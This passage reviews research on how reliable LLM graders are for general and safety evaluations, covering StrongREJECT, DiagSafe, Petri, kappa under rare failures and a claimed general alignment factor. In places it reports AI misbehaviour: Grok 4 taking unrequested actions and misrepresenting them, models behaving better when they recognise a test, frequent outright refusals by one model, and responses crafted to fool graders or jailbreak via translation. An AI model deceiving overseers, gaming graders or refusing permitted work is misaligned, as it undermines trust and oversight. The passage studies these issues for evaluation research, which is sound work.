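*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether graders follow their criteria, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each grader used five-point scales to compare a response with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict.

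If the overall verdict $o_i$ follows from the five ratings $f_{i1}$ to $f_{i5}$, some set of weights should predict it:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The researchers also fitted a version with squares and products of the ratings, in case graders combined them in a more complicated way. The table shows how much of the variation in overall verdicts the better-fitting version left unexplained.

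| Grader | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

The unexplained part could come from unstated criteria, weights that change with the request, or noise. Some of it may also come from formatting failures, because the software recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't extract an answer. The graders are old and mostly small, so the percentages may not hold for current graders.

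Most pairs of the five criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93, so style, safety and correctness behaved almost like a single factor. This may be because better models are better at everything, but correlations that high leave little evidence that a separate "safety" rating measures safety. Rating each criterion in a separate run changed the scores substantially but didn't change the ranking of models much.

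Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which estimate each model's strength from wins and losses. The five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in these ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the underlying verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of requests would remove much random noise even without the conversion, but not a bias that recurs in every comparison.

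A summed checklist can't have the first problem, because the verdicts fully determine the score. The problem can arise in WildBench's approach, where the grader reads a checklist and then chooses its own rating. The collapse into one factor could affect both methods, since adding up separate verdicts doesn't make them measure separate things.

### Whether graders measure length instead

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports ratings of language models' answers by both people and models, using rating scales rather than checklists. Each of 25 language models answered 20 prompts five times. Three frontier models rated all 2,500 answers on five statements, one of them about verbosity, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

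Verbosity meant unrequested extras, such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, so a long answer to a question that needed one shouldn't have counted as verbose. But the graders' verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with a model's average word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

Much of the gap may be due to noise. The human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits any correlation with them to about $\sqrt{0.31}$, or 0.56. Correcting for this raises their correlation with length from 0.44 to about 0.79, close to the graders' 0.87. Comparing correlations within each group is more informative, because noise shrinks all of a group's correlations by the same proportion. People's ratings correlated about equally with disclaimers (0.41) and length (0.44), while the graders' correlated much more strongly with length (0.87) than with disclaimers (0.48).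 This suggests that the graders relied more on length than people did, although the estimates are imprecise with only 25 models.

Scores can be reliable without measuring the intended quality. In the main part of the study, Contreras also gave the 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Its five scales were highly consistent, with Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was 0.09.

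The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, correlated 0.53 with the model graders' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. An evaluator who had compared only the two model-based measures would have found their agreement reassuring. The difference between the correlations was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) in a single test, so the finding needs to be replicated.

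### Reliability statistics that describe the responses

Even a reliability figure may not describe the grader. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated this with true checklists. Classical test theory is the traditional mathematics of test scores, and one of its standard statistics is KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no items. With $K$ items, let $p_j$ be the share of responses marked as meeting item $j$, and $s^2$ the variance of the total scores:

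$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

The KR-20 formula does not use the correct verdicts. Suppose half of the responses meet each item on a ten-item checklist, so the item variances sum to 2.5. If total scores have a standard deviation of 2.2, KR-20 is 0.54. If the responses are more alike and the standard deviation is 1.7, KR-20 falls to 0.15, even if the grader makes no mistakes in either case.

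Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from sentences that did or didn't meet each of ten checklist items, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, and 4.72% of the verdicts in its 180 usable outputs were wrong. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so an evaluator who treated KR-20 as the grader's reliability would have rated a perfect grader about the same.

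The near-match was partly luck, because Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same responses, which made the items look more consistent. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses differed in quality.

Two other statistics look like the probability of a correct pass or fail decision. The dependability index compares how far responses' true scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a decision matches the one a response would deserve on a much larger pool of similar items. The table gives each statistic for Haiku's verdicts and then for error-free verdicts.

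| Items needed to pass | Haiku's actual accuracy | Dependability index | Livingston–Lewis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 / 0.676 | 0.882 / 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 / 0.543 | 0.812 / 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 / 0.541 | 0.759 / 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 / 0.673 | 0.750 / 0.769 |

A perfect grader's accuracy would be 1 in every row, but both statistics are well below 1 for such a grader. At pass marks of 4 and 5, both are higher for Haiku than for the perfect grader. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is useful for judging the checklist rather than the grader, because it estimates whether a pass would hold with a different sample of items.

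Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on correct verdicts as well, and reporting false credit and missed credit for each item. Haiku gave false credit on 10.4% of unmet items and failed to credit 0.1% of met ones. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an evaluator would know which items to rewrite. An evaluator without labelled verdicts can still vary the wording of the instructions to learn how much the grader's decisions depend on it.

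The demonstration used one grader and artificial answers that contained each met item word for word, so the 4.72% figure is probably lower than it would be on ordinary text. The argument about the formulas doesn't depend on that figure.

### An audit that includes attempts to cheat

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, combine several kinds of evidence in one audit. It covers general criteria meant for use with many prompts, each scored from 0 to 10, so these are rating scales and not yes/no checklists. The audit has four parts:

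- Structural adequacy: whether each criterion tests one behaviour, is consistent, observable and specific, and has a clear scope, as decided by three models.
- Reliability: whether different graders agree, whether one grader repeats its choices, and whether scores survive a rewording of the criteria.
- Preference fit: whether the criteria apply to the prompts, measure different things, and help a grader predict which response people preferred.
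- Adversarial robustness: whether a response can score highly while violating the purpose of a criterion.

For the last part, one model writes responses designed to exploit a criterion, and another grades them. A third model, which isn't given the score, checks whether each high-scoring response is a real exploit. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and that the third model confirms as exploits. For example, a model grading on a criterion that calls for a helpful and factual answer might give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30.

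Roy and colleagues audited criteria from their own method and five earlier ones: AgentEval, Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ and Auto-Rubric. Agreement between graders is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Source of the criteria | Agreement between graders | Fool rate | Human preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
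| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI had nearly the same agreement between graders, but Inverse CAI's criteria were much easier to exploit. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the lowest fool rate. But its criteria applied to only about 3% of prompts in one dataset, and a criterion that seldom applies may be hard to exploit for that reason alone. Criteria from the six sources predicted preferences about equally well, so an evaluator who checked only preference prediction would have missed the large differences in robustness.

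The audit can also guide repairs. Roy and colleagues rewrote criteria under which bad responses had scored high, for example by adding a clause on what not to reward or by capping the score. They limited how much agreement could fall. The fool rate dropped from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. These rates are approximate because, in a check, human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the third model had flagged.

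The structural part examines only the criteria on the list, so a list can pass it while leaving out something important. Preference fit may not reveal the omission either if the people who chose between the responses overlooked the same thing. Roy and colleagues therefore exclude criteria that are meant to override preferences, such as minimum safety requirements.

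## What checklist scores say about model safety

Safety evaluators usually want to know whether a response would help someone do harm, whether the model deceived anyone, and whether it would do the same thing again. They approximate these questions with items that a grader can check in the text, such as whether the model refused, how specific any instructions it gave are, and whether its account of its own actions matches the record.

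An early substitute was to search for refusal phrases and count every other response as a successful jailbreak. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the outputs were empty or incoherent, so they gave no useful help even though the model hadn't refused.

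### StrongREJECT: a refusal item and two ratings

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests. A grading model first decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$). It then rates how convincing ($c$) and how specific ($s$) the response is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$S = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

If a response doesn't refuse and gets 4 for convincingness and 3 for specificity, its score is (4 + 3 - 2) / 8, or 0.625. A refusal always scores 0.

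A high rating on one scale can offset a low rating on the other. A fluent response with no usable detail could get a 5 and a 1 and score 0.5, the same as a response with two 3s. If the formula instead rescaled each rating to between 0 and 1 and multiplied the results, the fluent response would score 0 and the other 0.25.

A low score can mean that the model was unwilling to help or that it was unable to. Souly and colleagues deliberately combine the two in one score, because a useless answer doesn't help an attacker. They also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make a model's answers worse. But a developer planning a more capable model needs to know whether the current one is willing to help, so it makes sense to report the refusal verdict separately.

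To check the scores, five people rated 1,361 responses, and the researchers used the median rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the reference.

| Grader | Average bias | Average error, all responses | Average error, responses people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4 Judge, one harmfulness rating | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| HarmBench classifier, one verdict | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
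| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The published averages imply that people rated about three quarters of the responses completely harmless. StrongREJECT was very accurate on those, which kept its overall error low. On the responses that people considered at least partly harmful, its error was about a fifth of the scale, only slightly lower than GPT-4 Judge's.

### Several items or one careful question

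A newer comparison also favours structured scoring. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders, five of which used the same underlying model, on two sets of human-labelled responses. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one.

| Grader | F1, 400 mixed responses | Accuracy, 330 non-refusals | F1, 330 non-refusals |
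|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.5% | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.8% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| JailbreakBench, one verdict | 81.2% | 85.5% | 69.6% |

Only 73 of the 330 non-refusals were successful jailbreaks, so a grader that always answered "failed" would be right 77.9% of the time. JailbreakBench's accuracy of 85.5% is only 7.6 percentage points higher, and more than a third of the responses it flagged as successful were not.

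Structure can't be the whole reason the two leading methods did best, although Mu credits it. HarmBench, which gives a single verdict, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, while JailbreakRadar, which applies three criteria, did noticeably worse. One of JailbreakRadar's criteria accepts a response that only expresses willingness to help, so its standard is lenient despite having three parts.

A single question can also grade more accurately than a checklist. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared graders on 624 responses whose labels they had settled themselves. StrongREJECT's scoring guide was 90.5% accurate, and their own harmful-or-safe question was 98.6% accurate. Under the question's detailed instructions, partial help counts as harmful if someone could use it, a disclaimer doesn't excuse it, and repeating the request inside a role-play doesn't count as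 help. The comparison favours the question, because the same people wrote it and settled the labels, and they may have revised it after seeing its mistakes on these responses. But the result fits RAND's earlier finding that splitting the judgement into separate items hurt grading most on harmful requests. Clear rules for borderline cases may matter more than the number of items.

### DiagSafe: a safety checklist for each prompt

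DiagSafe, a benchmark from October 2026, includes such rules in its checklist items. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 3,489 prompts in English and Chinese, each with its own checklist. A model writes the checklist from the prompt and a policy for that type of harm, which safety experts have reviewed. Each checklist has 4.5 safety items on average. Each item names one harm that a response to the prompt could cause and lists exemptions, such as an explicit refusal or a neutral explanation of a concept.

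A response counts as unsafe if it triggers any item and no exemption applies, so harmless content elsewhere can't outweigh a serious failure. Eight more items, the same for every prompt, give a separate usefulness score from 0 to 3.

Li and colleagues used 236 human-labelled responses to compare three ways of instructing a grader. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the human labels.

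| Grader | Generic safe-or-unsafe question | Policy for the type of harm | Checklist for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |

For Hy3, the gain over the generic question is 19 responses. The policy alone made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from working out what the policy means for a particular prompt. The graders also agreed with one another on 93% to 95% of responses, instead of 80% to 91%.

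Hy3 both wrote the checklists and graded with them, which may have helped it interpret the items, but the other two graders improved too. On the safety pairs in RubricBench, by contrast, GPT-OSS-120B did worse with its own checklist than with none. In DiagSafe, the checklist writer had a reviewed policy to work from, and the graders only had to decide whether one response was unsafe, not which of two was better.

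The separate items also show differences that an overall unsafe rate doesn't. GPT-OSS-120B had a low unsafe rate, but its usefulness scores were mostly below 1.5 out of 3 because it often refused outright. Three other models had overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear prompts ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. The unsafe rate also counts two responses to a prompt about drug misuse equally, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro triggered two items by making the effects sound pleasant and MiniMax-M3 triggered all four, including one for production steps.

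The unsafe rate also depends heavily on the prompts. When Li and colleagues hid the same harmful aims inside complicated but ordinary-looking tasks, each model's rate rose to between 1.9 and 8.4 times its rate on the main set.

### Petri: ratings for whole conversations

Evaluators often need more than one message to detect deception, because they have to compare what a model did with what it later said. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model to play the user and set up a situation, and another to grade the whole conversation. Petri's *Scorer* documentation page lists 36 default dimensions, each rated from 1 to 10. They include user deception, cooperation with misuse and self-preservation, along with positive qualities such as admirable behaviour. The grader also quotes the conversation, so a person can check the passage behind a high deception rating.

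Several dimensions overlap, so a single lie could raise the ratings for "concerning", "needs attention" and "disappointing" as well as the one for deception.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 scenarios, each run with two models playing the user and graded by three models. Grok 4 had a high rate of deceiving users. When the researchers read its conversations, they found it often took actions nobody had requested and misrepresented them when questioned.

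Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the averages depend on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave. If 18 of the 181 scenarios tempt a model to lie and it lies in all 18, its average rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, could still be only 0.10.

Models can also recognise that they are in a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic made the test scenarios more realistic, which cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. But several models also acted on their own initiative less often. The researchers read the conversations and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to do so, which were now less obvious. A better score can therefore mean that the model noticed fewer chances to misbehave.

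### When nearly every response is safe

Percent agreement becomes misleading when failures are rare. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, graded Qwen 2.5 7B's responses to the StrongREJECT prompts with both a safe-or-unsafe label and the StrongREJECT score, counting any score above zero as a failure. When the model had basic safety instructions, the two measures agreed on 98.8% of responses, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.387.

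Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each measure reports a failure, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

From the published figures, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is (0.988 - 0.387) / (1 - 0.387), or 98.0%. The two measures' actual agreement was only 0.8 percentage points higher, out of a possible 2.

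If both measures report failures equally often, the figures imply roughly these counts for every 1,000 responses:

| | StrongREJECT: failure | StrongREJECT: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Label: unsafe | 4 | 6 |
| Label: safe | 6 | 984 |

Each measure flags 10 responses, but they have only 4 in common. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with either measure 99.0% of the time, which is more often than the two measures agree with each other. Without the safety instructions, failures were more common, and agreement fell to 95.8% but kappa rose to 0.634.

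Kappa falls as failures become rarer, even if the grader stays the same. A grader that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones has a kappa of 0.89 against the correct labels when half of the responses are unsafe, but 0.62 when 1% are. Publishing all four counts avoids this problem because readers can see how many failures each measure found and how many both found.

Rare failures also make it hard to tell whether a model would misbehave if someone asked again. Qwen gave no unsafe response in five tries on 4,923 of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, another safety benchmark. In 150 new tries per prompt, it failed at least once on 790 of those 4,923 prompts, or 16.0%. The overall unsafe rate was almost the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), so the average did not reveal these failures. A model with a 2% chance of failing a prompt on each try has a 90% chance of passing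 five tries but only a 5% chance of passing 150.

More tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 at random, about 14% of prompts that got only safe responses would have at least one flag after 150 tries. In a check of 200 responses, the automated label matched one researcher's judgement 80.0% of the time, so some of the 790 are probably false alarms.

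### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Agreement on unedited responses also doesn't show how a grader reacts to changes in a text. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a RAND software library that tests this by editing responses and checking whether the grader gives each edited version the verdict it should get. The table shows averages for four graders (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on two safety benchmarks.

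| Change to the response | Should the verdict change? | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rewritten to reverse the verdict | Yes | 63% | 50% |
| Line breaks, spaces or indentation | No | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Paraphrase | No | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | No | 77% | 65% |
| Exact copy | No | 68% | 83% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally cause more trouble than wording changes, except on FORTRESS. But the graders scored only 68% on exact copies of the HarmBench responses, so layout can't explain the whole shortfall on that benchmark. Each of these benchmarks also supplied only ten responses, so one response can move a grader's result by 10 percentage points.

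The 50% result for reversed FORTRESS responses suggests that graders missed half of the reversals, although some of the edits may have been too weak. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits, and reviewers accepted them without changes. In a separate test on AgentHarm, a benchmark of AI agents given harmful tasks, people had to correct 14 of the 16 records that a model had edited to show violations, mainly because of that model's safety training.

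The AgentHarm results also show why accuracy isn't enough to choose a safety grader. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded 26 of the 32 records correctly. Claude missed five of the 16 violations and flagged one acceptable record, while Gemini missed two violations and flagged four acceptable records. If a person reviews every flag, Gemini's errors are probably less dangerous.

### One factor behind 37 behaviours

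Safety scores for different behaviours often rise and fall together. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, privacy protection and acceptance of correction. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing an investor pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites increasingly impressive credentials when the model objects. Each scenario has its own list of pass and fail items. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, records which items apply and then gives an overall rating from 1 to 5.

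The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and a single component explained 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the next. Cronbach's alpha was 0.978, which could indicate redundancy. The 37 behaviours are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones by the earlier formula for effective items.

Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment is a unified trait, much like general intelligence in people. If they are right, evaluators could test a few behaviours and predict the rest, and training a model on one could improve others. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that didn't fit, with a slightly negative link to the general factor.

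The rival explanation is that the grader's general impression of each model affects every rating. The usual halo effect can't fully explain the result, because each behaviour is rated from a separate set of conversations. The impression would have to come from something common to a model's conversations, such as a careful, considerate tone. If the grader mistakes that tone for good behaviour, the model will get higher ratings on every behaviour.

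The checks on the grader don't rule out this possibility. Its ratings correlated 0.84 with people's on 50 conversations, but the grader and the people rarely agreed on which fail items applied (an F1 of 0.11, compared with 0.69 for pass items). This would be expected if the ratings were based on a general impression, though unclear items could have the same effect. Petrova and Burden also compared Claude with graders from OpenAI and Google and found almost no favouritism towards Claude models. That is good evidence against self-preference, but the same tone could raise all three graders' ratings.

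A multitrait-multimethod matrix could separate the two explanations. This is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which adapts the idea to language models, describes its purpose as separating real traits from effects of the measurement method. Here, the second method should leave no room for impressions. A program could check whether an agent's report gives the true number of failed tests, or whether a private record appears in any message it sends. The explanations predict different correlations across models:

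| Pair of measures | One trait | General impression |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and privacy, both from the model grader | High | High |
| Honesty from a program, privacy from the model grader | High | Low |
| Honesty from a program, honesty from the model grader | High | Lower |

The second row is the most important because one of its two measures doesn't depend on impressions, so a shared impression can't raise the correlation. An easier test would be to rewrite every model's responses in the same neutral style, without changing what the model did, and have the grader rate them again.

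Neither test would explain why the behaviours go together. Developers may train for all of them at once, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge, and more capable models may handle the scenarios better. The general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of capabilities across the 19 models with both scores. To find out whether the behaviours are really linked, researchers would have to train a model on one behaviour and measure the effect on the others.

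Other studies suggest that the number of factors depends on what evaluators include. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed scores from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors. A single-factor model explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. One factor was strictness about refusing, with tests of harmful requests at one end and a test of needless refusals at the other. It was almost unrelated to another factor, defined by Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) measured only refusal and found a single dimension behind refusals of many kinds of harmful request. Neither result rules out a grader effect in the 37-behaviour study, because that study used different tests.

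### Expert assessments and later behaviour

Few studies compare safety scores with expert assessments of harm, and none discussed here compares them with harm that later occurred. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that correlated model graders' scores with experts' ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one dimension of a psychosocial safety scale, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 on counselling responses rated on five safety dimensions. These correlations measure agreement about a text, since the experts did not follow what happened to patients.

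The gap between checklist scores and actual safety is wider for misuse. StrongREJECT used human raters from a commercial labelling service and requests that anyone with internet access could write a good answer to within an hour. Choosing such requests keeps the benchmark safe to publish, but a score of 1.0 doesn't show that a response gave an attacker anything new. Specialists could judge that by comparing each response with what is already easy to find.

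Petrova and Burden suggest comparing their scores with incident reports and user complaints in future work. Such a study would need to record the scores before a model's release and account for how many people use the model, since a popular model will produce more complaints even if it is safer.
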